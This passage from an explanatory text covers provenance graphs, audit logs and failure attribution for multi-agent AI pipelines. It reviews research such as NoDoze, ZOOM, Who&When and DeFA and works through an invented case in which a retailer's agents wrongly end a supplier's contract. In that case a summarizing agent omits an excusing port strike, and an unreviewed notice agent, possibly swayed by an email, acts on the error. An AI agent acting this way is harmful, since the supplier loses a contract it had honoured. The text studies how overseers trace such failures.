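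NoDoze (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, *NODOZE*, 2019) leaves the log intact and highlights the rarest paths. For each event, it takes how often the program has done the same thing to the same target in the company's history and divides that by how often the program has done it to any target. Suppose the company's browsers made connections on 1,000 machine-days (one machine on one day) and contacted a certain site on two of them. The ratio is 0.002, which makes the connection suspicious. NoDoze combines these ratios along each path, so an ordinary event looks more suspicious if the events around it are unusual.

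Hassan and colleagues tested NoDoze on 364 security alerts from a company with 191 monitored machines. Fifty came from attacks they had staged, and 314 were false alarms. With the cutoff set to keep all 50 attack alerts, NoDoze dismissed 84% of the false alarms. For ten of the attacks, it also reduced graphs that had between 848 and 8,323 items to graphs with between 8 and 23. One of those ten reduced graphs lacked 12% of the attack's control links and 16% of its data links, partly because the true path was longer than the search allowed.

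NoDoze requires no changes to programs, but it can be slow. Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) argue in *Carbon Filter* that provenance-based methods may take over a minute per alert, while security products can produce tens of millions of alerts a day.

Rarity is also an unreliable sign of an attack. Inam and colleagues point out that NoDoze works only if the attack includes something anomalous, and careful attackers use ordinary tools in ordinary ways. The 2020 survey mentions gitpwnd, an attack that operates entirely through Git, which developers use every day to share code. Later systems have not solved the problem. *SherAgent* (2026), which uses a language model to refine an investigator's queries, reports that existing tools still return many irrelevant items and that simply handing the investigation to a language model often fails.

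### Two hundred steps of an AI agent

Most AI agents have the same loop structure as the programs in Lee and colleagues' study, but treating each turn as a unit doesn't prevent dependency explosion if the agent's software sends the whole history back to the model on every turn. Step 2 may then depend on step 1, step 3 on steps 1 and 2, and so on. A run of 200 steps has 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 possible links, compared with 199 if each step used only the one before it.

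Most of the browser's possible dependencies were false, because it never combined data from the 225 connections to make the file. A language model, however, combines everything in its context, so marking bytes and following them through the model would mark every output with every input. It would be more useful to know how much each passage affected the output, but the log doesn't record that.

But a complete context also gives an auditor a definite list of what the model received, which an ordinary process log lacks. If the email is not in the policy agent's context, it could have affected the finding only by changing what an earlier agent wrote.

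### Which remedies carry over

Splitting the work by task helps if each task starts with a fresh context. Suppose the retailer divides the 200 steps into ten tasks of 20 and passes only a short summary from each task to the next. Each task has 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 possible links, so there are 1,900 within the tasks and nine between them. The last step may still depend indirectly on the first, but any influence carried in the context has to pass through the nine summaries, which are short enough for a person to read. The auditor should check the summaries for more than quotations, because an email could make a summary harsher without appearing in it.

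Declared inputs narrow the context further. The retailer's software could give the policy agent only the delivery figures and the policy, and record both as inputs. The declaration is reliable because the software enforces it. If the model received everything and then listed what it used, the list would need checking, as Lin and colleagues found when they asked models to name the sentences behind their answers.

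Removing exact repeats greatly reduces storage. If each step adds 500 tokens, storing the full context at all 200 steps takes about 10 million tokens, while storing each addition once takes 100,000. The retailer loses no information as long as it also records which additions went into each context and in what order. Removing repeats does not reduce the number of links, which remains 19,900.

Dropping dead ends from an agent's provenance graph is riskier than dropping them from an audit log. If the notice agent searched for a contact person at the supplier and found nobody, the empty result stayed in its context and may be why it sent a formal notice instead of asking about the delays.

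Rarity is also a poor guide. NoDoze can count events because programs produce the same ones repeatedly, once it has removed details such as user names and times. Messages in natural language seldom recur word for word, so the retailer would have to group them by topic before counting them. If managers often emailed to ask for fewer suppliers, the ranking would put this email near the bottom, even if it had determined the outcome.

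### Estimating the influence of a passage

Context attribution is the attempt to measure how much each passage in a context affected an output. A common approach is to remove passages in different combinations and see how the probability of the original output changes. This gives each passage a score, whereas Lin and colleagues search for a minimal set of sentences.

The scores depend on how one calculates them. Suppose the notice agent's model had these probabilities of deciding to send the notice:

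| Context includes | Probability of sending |
|---|---|
| The finding and the email | 0.99 |
| The finding only | 0.97 |
| The email only | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.02 |

If an expert removes one passage at a time, the email and the finding both seem almost irrelevant, because removing the email lowers the probability by only 0.02 and removing the finding lowers it by only 0.04. But either passage is nearly enough by itself. Another expert might average the email's effect with the finding present (0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02) and without it (0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93), which gives 0.475. The same method gives 0.495 for the finding. The retailer's expert could truthfully report a score of 0.02 for the email and the supplier's expert a score of 0.475, using the same model and the same four probabilities.

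Twenty passages can be kept or removed in more than a million combinations, so software tests a sample and estimates the rest. Removing text can also create a context that the model would not normally receive. For example, a notice agent without a finding might ask for one, which shows little about how the finding affected its output when it was included.

Attribution errors accumulate along a pipeline. If each attribution were right 90% of the time and the errors were independent, a chain of ten would be entirely right only 35% of the time.

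### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow tracking software labels each input with its source and gives every model output all the labels in that call's context, so it doesn't have to estimate influence inside the model. It can then check the labels before an agent acts. The retailer might label the email "unverified message" and require a person's approval for any notice with that label. This rule would have held the supplier's notice for approval, whether or not the email affected it.

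If the software tracks every channel, a missing label is strong evidence that the email played no part, but a label shows only that the email could have had an effect. Labels also spread as dependencies do. If an agent with a growing context reads the email at step 3, all 197 later steps carry its label, and people who must approve each one may stop looking closely. Stored data needs labels too, or the email will lose its label when one pipeline saves it as a note and another reads it back.

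A separate model call can limit the spread by reading the email and returning a single choice from a fixed list, such as "complaint", "invoice" or "other". The notice agent receives only that word. The email can still affect which word the agent receives, but any argument it contains for having fewer suppliers no longer reaches the agent.

The same restriction can remove information that an agent needs. If the collecting agent had to fill in a form with fields only for total and late deliveries, the provenance of the policy agent's finding would be easy to follow, but the port strike would still be missing from it.

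## Making large provenance graphs readable to people

A provenance graph can be correct and still be too large for anyone to read. Borkin, Yeh and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation of Filesystem Provenance Visualization Tools*, describe a five-minute software compilation whose record had 46,100 nodes (files, processes and other items) and 157,455 edges. They interviewed seven experts, who could analyze small parts of such graphs but usually had to read the raw data line by line to understand the whole. Diagrams of boxes and lines become cluttered beyond a few hundred nodes.

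An auditor who knows which output to investigate can trace the graph backward from it and ignore the rest. A manager who wants to know what a pipeline did last month has no particular output to start from and needs a condensed version of the graph.

### Letting the reader choose the steps

One way to shorten a graph is to ask readers which steps they care about. ZOOM, a system from the University of Pennsylvania, does this with user views. A view groups a workflow's steps and hides the data passed between steps in the same group. *Querying and Managing Provenance through User Views in Scientific Workflows* (Biton, Davidson and colleagues, 2008) defines these views formally.

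*Zoom\*UserViews* (Biton, Cohen-Boulakia and Davidson, 2007) gives the example of two biologists, Joe and Mary, who use the same eight-step workflow to infer what a protein does. Both care about the steps that check annotations, align sequences and build an evolutionary tree. Mary also cares about a step that modifies the alignment, but Joe doesn't, so his view groups that step with the alignment. When they ask what went into a certain result, only Mary's answer includes two data items that passed between the alignment and the modification.

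ZOOM produces these answers in three steps:

1. It follows the full record back from the result to everything behind it.
2. It removes any data that passed between steps in the same group.
3. It replaces each remaining step with its group.

Readers only have to flag the steps they consider relevant, and ZOOM creates the groups. Each relevant step goes in a separate group, which may also contain irrelevant steps. The grouping must not add or remove paths between relevant steps.

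A hand-drawn view can easily break these rules. Suppose an engineer at the retailer puts the mail-sorting step and the summarizing agent into one group because both process text:

```
Full record
  email    → mail sorting → note    → notice agent
  figures  → summarizing  → summary → policy agent

Grouped view
  email, figures → text processing → note    → notice agent
                                   → summary → policy agent
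```

In the grouped view, the email asking for fewer suppliers appears to lead to the policy agent, although the full record contains no such path. The supplier's lawyer might conclude that the email could have influenced the finding of a breach.

A poor grouping can also hide a dependency. If the engineer combined the policy agent and the notice agent into a group called "decision", the finding passed between them would disappear. A reader would see the summary and the email go in and the notice come out, but could not tell that the email arrived only after the policy check. In *Detecting and resolving unsound workflow views for correct provenance analysis*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2009) call a view unsound if it does not preserve the data flow between tasks. They study how to find such views and correct them with as few changes as possible.

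Even a view that follows the rules can mislead. Suppose a manager flags every agent except the summarizing agent, which seems only to shorten text. ZOOM could then merge it with the collecting agent without adding or losing a path. The merged group would show the delivery rows going in and the summary coming out, but it would hide the collecting agent's figures, including the mention of the port strike. ZOOM protects the connections between flagged steps, but the manager would already have to suspect the summarizing agent to know to flag it.

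### Merging nodes with the same history

*Aggregation by Provenance Types* (Moreau, 2015) describes a method that requires the reader to choose only a number, k. It merges nodes whose histories look the same up to k links back, and counts the nodes and edges it merges.

Suppose the retailer's pipeline sent 200 notices in a month, and its developers labeled each item in the record with a type such as `Sending`, `Finding` or `Email`. The method would group the 200 sending activities as follows:

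| k | What the method compares | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The activity's own type | 200 sending activities |
| 1 | Also the types of whatever it used | 197 that used only a finding, and 3 that used a finding and an email |
| 2 | Also the types two links back | Possibly more groups, if the findings came about in different ways |

The summary is a smaller graph with one node for each group. If a display thickens edges that represent more links, the three unusual notices appear as a thin line beside a thick one, and an auditor may decide to investigate them.

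Moreau tried the method on six graphs. With k set to 2, it cut the number of nodes three- to tenfold in five of them, except for PROV agents, which were few to begin with. The sixth graph, which described people editing a document, barely shrank because few of its nodes had similar histories. A larger k preserves more distinctions, but the computation can grow exponentially with k.

One of the graphs came from a project in which volunteers drew evacuation routes on a map and voted on one another's work. A thin edge in its summary led Moreau to an unusual event. When volunteers voted against a route, the system also recorded a vote against the set of routes that contained it. But the same summary had merged voting with drawing a route, because both used a building and involved a user following a plan. The plans were different, but they had no recorded history or specific type, so the method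 treated them as the same.

The retailer could lose sight of its three emails in this way if every notice also used a letter template. If the developers had given templates and emails the same type, `Document`, and the graph had no history for either, the emails would be grouped with the templates at every value of k.

The missing port strike is even harder to find with this method, which compares types and links, not text. The summary that left out the strike has the same kind of history as a complete summary, so the method would group them together.

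Moreau checked the results by discussing them with the expert who had produced the evacuation record. He did not test whether other readers understood the summaries.

### A test with 27 readers

Borkin and colleagues ran such a test for a display called InProv. They had first grouped nodes by how closely they were connected, but this confused users, and one expert did not recognize their own record. They then grouped nodes by time, because computer activity tends to come in bursts. Their software starts a new group wherever the gap between two events is more than twice the average.

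InProv draws each group as a ring, with nodes around the edge and arrows across the middle. A reader can open part of a ring to see the nodes inside it, and a list at the top of the screen shows the path taken so far. Borkin and colleagues compared InProv with Orbiter, which draws a conventional, zoomable diagram of boxes and lines.

The 27 participants were 13 IT staff, ten scientists and four provenance researchers, all from the Harvard community. Each performed eight tasks, switching between the two tools, with up to five minutes for each task. One task was to find the process that had aligned and warped a patient's medical images. Another was to work out which application a user had started before their computer began "acting weird". Some participants saw nodes grouped by time in both tools, while others saw a conventional grouping based on which process had started which.

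| | InProv | Orbiter |
|---|---|---|
| Small graphs (42 to 346 nodes), correct answers | 81% | 83% |
| Large graphs (1,192 to 5,480 nodes), correct answers | 65% | 50% |
| Large graphs, average time | 167 seconds | 206 seconds |
| Large graphs grouped by process, correct answers | 38% | 38% |
| Large graphs grouped by time, correct answers | 89% | 61% |

The choice of display made no significant difference on small graphs. On large graphs, the grouping mattered more than the display, and InProv had no advantage when it used the conventional grouping. Most wrong answers came from people who ran out of time, and other people got lost among the nested groups.

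These results are encouraging, but the largest graph in the test had only about an eighth as many nodes as the record of the five-minute job. The participants also had a specific question each time, with an answer experts had already agreed on, whereas people in a real dispute may not know what to look for.

Grouping by time could also work badly for the supplier's contract, because the mail-sorting pipeline saved the email three days before the review. A reader who opened only the group for the review would not see where the email came from.

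### Questions in plain language

Readers can also leave the graph alone and ask a language model about it. Souza and colleagues built an AI agent for Flowcept that translates questions into queries:

1. As records arrive, the software maintains a list of the workflow's tasks, their input and output fields, and a few example values.
2. When a user asks a question, the software sends it to a language model with this list, some worked examples and a set of guidelines, such as which field to use for start times.
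3. The model writes a query, and the software runs it on the recent records.
4. The user receives a table, chart or short text, along with the code of the query.

The model doesn't need the full record to write the query, so the method can handle records that would not fit in its context.

Souza and colleagues tested this with 20 questions about a simple mathematical workflow. They wrote a correct query for each, then had two language models score the agent's queries from 0 to 1. GPT-4 received 0.97 from the GPT judge and 0.91 from the Claude judge, while Claude Opus 4 received 0.97 and 0.94. GPT-4's score rose from 0.06 with a basic description of its job to 0.92 with examples and guidelines added, and to 0.97 with everything.

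The high scores probably overstate how well the system performs, because its developers used the test results to improve the guidelines. A live test on a chemistry workflow is more informative. A scientist asked ten questions about calculations on ethanol, and GPT-4 wrote the queries. Souza and colleagues report that over 80% of the answers were at least partly correct, though their list shows exactly eight out of ten. One of the eight gave the right energy in the wrong unit.

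In one of the two wrong answers, the agent reported that ethanol had 81 atoms instead of nine because it had added up the atoms of every molecule and fragment in the record. A chemist would notice the error immediately, but a manager asking about a supplier might not be able to spot a similar one. The displayed code would reveal the mistake only to someone who can read code.

The models did worst on questions about how tasks and data connect. Souza and colleagues leave tracing causes over several steps to future work, although the supplier's lawyer would want to do exactly that. Newer models may write better queries, but the answers would still depend on what the user asks. If the manager asked how many deliveries were late, the correct answer would be 14. Only someone who knew about the policy's exception would think to ask how many of those were excused.

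Prepared queries avoid the risk that a model will write a bad one. In May 2026, Aryan and Ekaputra's *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems* presented several for an AI agent that repairs software. One lists the actions in a run, another finds later actions that used the same file, and a third lists the actions that a policy blocked and why. The third is possible because the system records each refusal as an event. The paper describes the first as a causal explanation, but it links each action only to the one immediately before it, which establishes only their order.

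The researchers also designed a study to test whether these explanations help developers more than ordinary text logs do. Each participant would diagnose faults with both, and the researchers would compare speed and accuracy. They have not run the study. Their results cover 15 runs of one small coding task and the speed of the queries, which typically took between 13 and 31 milliseconds.

### The supplier's contract in five lines

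Suppose the manager responsible for the retailer's pipeline asks for a short account of why the contract ended. A summary with one line per agent might read:

1. The collecting agent found 112 deliveries, 14 of them late.
2. The summarizing agent condensed these figures.
3. The scoring agent gave the supplier a poor score.
4. The policy agent found that 12.5% of deliveries were late, above the limit of 10%.
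5. The notice agent sent a notice ending the contract.

Every line of the summary is true and in the right order, but it leaves out the port strike, the update to the scoring model, the email, and the fact that nobody reviewed the notice.

Leaving out the strike misleads a manager deciding whether to stand by the notice more than any other omission. The policy excuses delays caused by strikes, so line 4 describes a mistake, but a manager who didn't know about the strike would probably conclude that the pipeline had applied the policy correctly. The other omitted facts raise doubts about the process, but none of them would show that the supplier had kept to the policy.

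Adding "nine of them during a port strike" to line 1 would take seven words, but the person or program writing the summary would have to know that the policy treats strikes differently.

Other readers would need different additions. An engineer investigating a sudden rise in poor scores would need to know about the model update. The supplier's lawyer, who suspects that the retailer wanted fewer suppliers anyway, would need the email. Including all these details would make the account more useful to each of them but also longer, and a real run would have many more details to consider. Whoever writes a summary has to decide what matters before the reader knows the answer.

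The retailer can make a bad choice easier to correct by keeping the full record and linking each line to the steps behind it. The manager could then open line 1 and find the strike in the collecting agent's output, but might never do so because nothing in the five lines looks wrong.

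## Finding the step that decided an outcome

If the manager does go back to the full record, the next task is failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step responsible for the failed run. In the supplier's case, the responsible step could be the summary that left out the port strike, the policy check that relied on that summary, or the notice agent's decision to send the notice. Researchers have tested how well people and language models identify the responsible step, but they do not all define it the same way.

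### Correctable errors and inevitable failures

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error by imagining a correction. They write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. The test for a mistake at step t of a failed run is as follows:

1. Keep every step before t as it was.
2. Replace the action at t with a correct one.
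3. Adjust the later actions accordingly, which gives a new run τ′.
4. If Z(τ′) = 0, the mistake at t is a decisive error.

When a run contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. For the retailer, failure means ending a contract with a supplier that had followed the policy. Correcting the summary should have prevented this, so the error in the summary is the obvious candidate for the decisive error.

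The third instruction is ambiguous about the later actions. They could be whatever the same agents would have done after the correction, so that a fix counts only if those agents then succeed. Or they could be correct actions, in which case fixing the first serious mistake would make almost any run succeed. The two readings lead to different answers for the supplier if the notice agent would have ended the contract anyway because of the email asking for fewer suppliers.

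In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the earliest point from which every feasible continuation of the run fails. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it through two steps later, they attribute the failure to the fact-checker, because the run was still recoverable until then. Under the first definition, the decisive error would be the invented fact, because it came earlier and correcting it would also have prevented the failure.

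Which step was decisive depends on which actions count as feasible. The notice agent could have declined to write to the supplier, so on a literal reading the failure became inevitable only when it called `send_notice`. Chen and colleagues avoid this result by considering each agent's role. If the policy agent's instructions required it to check the summary against the delivery data, its check is the decisive step. If they required it only to compare a percentage with a limit, the decisive step is the summary.

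Neither definition works well when several errors combine. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *DCFA* that if no single correction would rescue the run, the decisive error is the one whose correction would reduce the failure most. In their example, three agents had to find a missing character in a program. At step 8, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language's operators. At step 9, the coordinating agent passed them on without checking, and at step 12, a third agent made up an answer from them. Wang and colleagues identify step 12 as the decisive error, because correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped without fully solving the problem. They had a language model estimate the effect of each correction instead of rerunning the agents.

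An engineer may also want to know where the failure began, which may be before the decisive step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines the origin of a failure as the earliest step at which the run's state deviated in a way that led to the failure.

| What the definition looks for | Step in the supplier's run |
|---|---|
| The earliest error whose correction would have led to success | The summary, provided that the later agents would then have acted correctly |
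| The earliest point at which failure was inevitable | The policy check, if verifying the summary was part of that agent's job |
| The correction that would have helped most | Unknown until somebody tests the corrections |
| The earliest deviation that led to the failure | The summary |

*DCFA*, by Wang and colleagues, describes TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark from Deshpande and colleagues, as covering all the errors in a run instead of singling out the decisive one. In the supplier example, a complete list would include the omission of the strike and any failure to check the summary, and the manager would still have to decide which mattered more.

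### How people label failed runs

The definition from Zhang and colleagues describes an experiment, but the labels in their benchmark, Who&When, come from people who read logs. *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out this difference. Every score on the benchmark therefore measures agreement with those people's judgment, whether or not correcting the steps they labeled would have saved the runs.

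Who&When contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. A program called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single task, and each contributed one log. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system with five agents. The tasks are questions that require actions such as searching the web and reading files. The CaptainAgent systems took 8.7 steps on average, while Magentic-One took 51.6.

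Three experts labeled the logs in three rounds. They first divided the logs among themselves and recorded the responsible agent, the decisive step and an explanation for each. They marked 15% to 30% of their own labels as uncertain. In the second round, they discussed the uncertain cases until everyone was persuaded. Finally, each expert checked some of another's labels. The work took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per log. The experts sometimes had to visit a website themselves to tell whether an agent had missed a fact on it or the fact was never there.

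Other projects have measured how much people agree before any discussion. Chen and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Agreement seems to fall as runs get longer. On a similar scale, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement of 0.91 on the critical step in customer service runs averaging 29 steps, but 0.67 in programming runs averaging 120.

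People can disagree about which step decided an outcome without anyone being mistaken. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible attributions, and that benchmarks with one right answer make language models look worse at attribution than they are. The retailer's engineers could reasonably disagree about the summary and the policy check even if they agreed on every event in the trace.

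### What language models can find in a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model as a judge:

- **All at once:** the model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step remains.

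With GPT-4o as the judge, the all-at-once method identified the agent most accurately, at 53.5% on average. The step-by-step method identified the step most accurately, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. All three methods had close to zero accuracy on the longest logs.

Later methods have done much better. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, use a language model to work out which steps depend on which. The model then traces each suspicious event back to its sources and forward to its effects, and compares the candidates. Deng and colleagues also reran the three original methods with the same newer models, which makes the comparison fairer. The table gives their results on all 184 logs with GLM-5.2:

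| Method | Correct agent | Correct step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

In one example, a system of agents had to find how many films appear in two rankings. A browsing agent retrieved a table at step 12, another agent compared the rankings at step 16, and the system answered "five" at step 19. The correct answer was six. The table from step 12 had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the agent at step 16 left it out and counted the film below it instead. DeFA therefore identified step 16 as the decisive step, as the human experts had.

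The last column of the table matters to engineers who plan to read the log themselves and only need to know roughly where to look. For that purpose, having this model read the whole log at once works almost as well as DeFA. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it worked slightly better than DeFA.

DeFA's score may not be the highest of 2026. Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, start from the final result and select earlier steps by following handoffs between agents and recurring pieces of text. They report better step accuracy than ten other methods, not including DeFA, with 66% to 90% fewer tokens than the most accurate of those methods in each main test. The choice of method can also matter more than the age of the model. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, still used GPT-4o and found the labeled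 step in 50.0% of the automatically assembled systems' logs and 32.8% of Magentic-One's.

Better records help too. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full context it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with each step's complete input, the agents' configuration and the system's code. They gave GPT-4o tools to look through these records and then removed parts of them:

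| What the judge could see | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| The complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| No configuration or code | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

In the supplier's case, a log of outputs would show that the policy agent found a breach, but the judge could not tell from it whether the strike was missing from the agent's prompt or the agent had ignored it. The retailer would fix these two failures in different places.

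### When the researchers cause the error

When researchers deliberately introduce an error into a successful run, they know where it is. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs made this way. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset includes only runs in which the introduced error turned success into failure. Its labels therefore have an experimental basis that the original benchmark's labels lack.

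Scores on such runs are high, but they may not show how well a method handles ordinary failures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program to rank the steps of a run by the words and word fragments they contain. It found the exact step in 90.9% of the Who&When Pro runs and in 27.1% of TraceElephant's failures, which happened without intervention. Training data may explain part of this gap, since the program had 6,257 labeled runs from Who&When Pro and only 218 from TraceElephant.

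Another part may come from traces of the researchers' intervention. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 Who&When Pro runs of an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the introduced error, because the software that resumed the run did not record any more. A rule that picks the last step with reasoning, without using the text, is therefore right in 99.7% of the runs, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1, which read them.

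Xu and Gao then trained smaller models on these labels. The models scored at least 99.7%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 lost about four points. On a different benchmark, a classifier that saw only the words of the current step found 66% of the introduced errors and 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of the introduced errors and 55% of the natural ones.

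The missing strike is a natural failure too, and a classifier that read the summary alone would find nothing unusual in its wording.

### What a replay needs

All of these judges predict what would have happened if a step had been different. Liao and colleagues call the last stage of their method counterfactual verification, but they explain that a model assesses each correction without rerunning the system. A replay tests the prediction by restoring the pipeline to a saved point, changing one thing, and letting it continue.

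To replay the supplier's review, an expert would first need the state saved at the chosen point. This includes each agent's context and anything else the agents could read, such as the shared store of notes that held the email. If the store has changed since the review, the notice agent might read different notes in the replay.

The expert would also need the same model versions. Tracing tools can record a version's exact name, but providers retire old models, and a customer who used one through the provider's service normally has no copy. The expert could run the test on the model's successor, but that would only show how the successor behaves. The agents in the automatically assembled Who&When systems ran on a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so checking those labels by replay would require access to that version. The retailer's own scoring model would be easier to test if the retailer kept the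 files of both versions. It could then give each version the same summary and find out whether the update made the score worse.

Tools and data must stay frozen as well. The expert can replace each tool with a program that returns the recorded response, which also prevents the replay from sending the supplier another notice. But a changed run may make a request that the original run didn't. For example, if the policy agent learns about the strike and asks for the dates of the late deliveries, there may be no recorded response. The expert would then need a copy of the database from that day, or would have to invent a response, which could affect the result.

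Finally, one replay is rarely enough, because the same model can respond differently to the same context. Part of this variation is deliberate and comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses among likely next tokens. At temperature zero, the model should always choose the most likely token. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to an open Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting and still got 80 different answers.

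They traced the variation to how servers batch requests from many users. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the order can change the total because computers round each result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference this small can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. When He and colleagues rewrote the calculations so that batch size made no difference, all 1,000 answers matched. A company that uses a model through somebody else's service usually can't make that change, so its expert has to repeat each replay and count the outcomes.

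### Studies that rerun the agents

Chen and colleagues tested whether replay improves attribution. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model reads the trace and proposes up to three candidate steps. For each one, it describes what the agent should have done.
2. The software replays the run up to the candidate step and changes the agent's input to steer it away from the error.
3. The run continues for three more steps, at a temperature of 0.3.
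4. The method checks whether the agent now behaves as described and whether the earlier problem returns.

Replay raised average step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% and average agent accuracy from 65.9% to 66.7%. This is a small gain for the extra work, though step accuracy rose more for the software engineering agent, from 29.6% to 34.1%.

Because of the three-step limit, the method also doesn't test whether the corrected run succeeds. Chen and colleagues chose this limit because many failures came from problems in the overall system design, so even a good correction often didn't lead to success. Longer replays also picked up more random variation from later steps. Their result can support the claim that a step was faulty, but not the claim that correcting it would have made the run succeed.

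*AgenTracer* (2025) uses interventions to produce training data. It corrects steps in failed runs and introduces errors into successful ones, then checks whether the outcome changes. This has produced more than 2,000 runs in which the step that decided the outcome is labeled. Deng and colleagues mention several other systems of this kind. FAMAS repeats a failed task many times and looks for steps that vary with the outcome, while REFLECT and CausalFlow change individual steps and replay what follows.

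*CARE* (2026) describes a more cautious procedure for customer service agents. Where possible, it replays a failure while varying the model, the agent's instructions and the tools separately. If this does not isolate a cause, the failure keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". The supplier's contract may well belong under that label. The procedure is meant to keep developers from blaming the model for a broken tool, because they may end up training the model to work around it.

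### Eighty replays of the supplier's review

Suppose an expert restores the retailer's pipeline to the moment after the summarizing agent finished. The expert has the original model versions, a copy of the notes and a harmless substitute for `send_notice`. There are two changes to test. One adds the missing words about the strike to the summary, and the other removes the email from the notes. The expert runs each combination 20 times, which takes about half an hour if each replay is as fast as the original run. The counts are invented, like the rest of the example:

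| Summary | Email | Notices sent in 20 replays |
|---|---|---|
| Omits the strike | Present | 19 |
| Mentions the strike | Present | 12 |
| Omits the strike | Removed | 17 |
| Mentions the strike | Removed | 1 |

If the expert had stopped after removing the email, the retailer could have claimed the email made no difference. The count fell only from 19 to 17, and two sets of 20 identical runs would often differ by that much. But once the summary mentioned the strike, removing the email reduced the count from 12 to 1. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand such comparisons. The email had a large effect, but it was hard to see while the false impression of a breach was enough to produce the notice.

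The same is true of the summary, to a lesser extent. Restoring the strike prevents some notices, but most replays still end with one. When the email is removed, restoring the strike prevents nearly all the notices.

The first definition of a decisive error is hard to apply to these counts because it does not specify how often a correction has to work. Correcting the summary led to success in eight of 20 replays, so the summary was not decisive if a correction has to work more often than not. The summary was decisive if we assume that the later agents would have acted correctly, because a notice agent that followed the policy would have disregarded the email. The rule from *DCFA* also selects the summary, since restoring the strike prevented seven more notices than changing nothing, while removing the email prevented two more.

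### Why neither input is "the" cause

A common way to test whether something caused an outcome is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. This test fails when two things are each enough to produce the outcome. Suppose two people throw stones at a window, and both stones hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. If either stone had missed, the other would still have broken the window, so the test gives the absurd result that neither stone broke it.

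Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation, meaning the causes of one particular event, that can handle such cases. In plain words, something is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. Both it and the outcome really happened.
2. There is a permitted way to fix the other facts of the case so that, with those facts fixed, changing the suspected cause changes the outcome.
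3. It contains no unnecessary parts.

To simplify the counts, suppose the pipeline sends a notice whenever the summary omits the strike or the email is present. In the actual run, both were true. The pipeline would still send the notice if only one of them changed, so neither passes the everyday test.

Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version allows the other facts to differ from what really happened, within limits, so we can imagine the run without the email. In that run, the notice goes out if the summary omits the strike but not if the summary mentions it, so the omission is a cause. The email is a cause too, by the same argument with the roles reversed.

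In 2015, Halpern proposed a stricter version in which the other facts may be held only at their actual values. With the other input unchanged, neither restoring the omitted strike nor removing the email prevents the notice. Only changing both does, so under this version the omission and the email are two parts of a single cause. The two versions define "cause" differently, but neither gives the retailer or the supplier's lawyer grounds to name one input and dismiss the other.

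Hana Chockler and Halpern (2004) also proposed a measure of how much responsibility each cause bears. It is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the cause makes a difference by itself. The omission and the email each need one other change, so both score 1/2. The split is less even if we use the counts to average each input's effect with and without the other, as in the earlier example of context attribution. The omission then scores 0.575 and the email 0.325. The averages are more sensitive to how often each input changed the result, but they describe many runs, and the lawyer is asking about one.

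The simplified rule also hides a limit of the replays. Unless the expert can reproduce the exact calculations of the original run, they can't show whether restoring the strike alone would have prevented the notice. With the strike restored and the email present, 12 of 20 replays ended with a notice and eight did not. If the original run was like those eight, restoring the strike alone would have prevented the notice, and the omission would pass even the everyday test. If it was like the other 12, the omission and the email were each sufficient. The proportion is also uncertain, because 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 81%.

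The answer also depends on what the expert chose to vary. The analysis can't show whether the manager's decision to let the pipeline send notices without review was a cause, because all 80 replays left that decision unchanged. If a reviewer who knew about the strike would have stopped every notice, the lack of review was also a cause. Testing every combination of ten possible changes 20 times each would take 20,480 replays, so somebody has to decide which causes to test, and the retailer and the supplier may want to test different ones. Replays also can't show whether any of these causes was the retailer's reason for ending the contract.

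## Whether an agent's recorded reasoning explains its action

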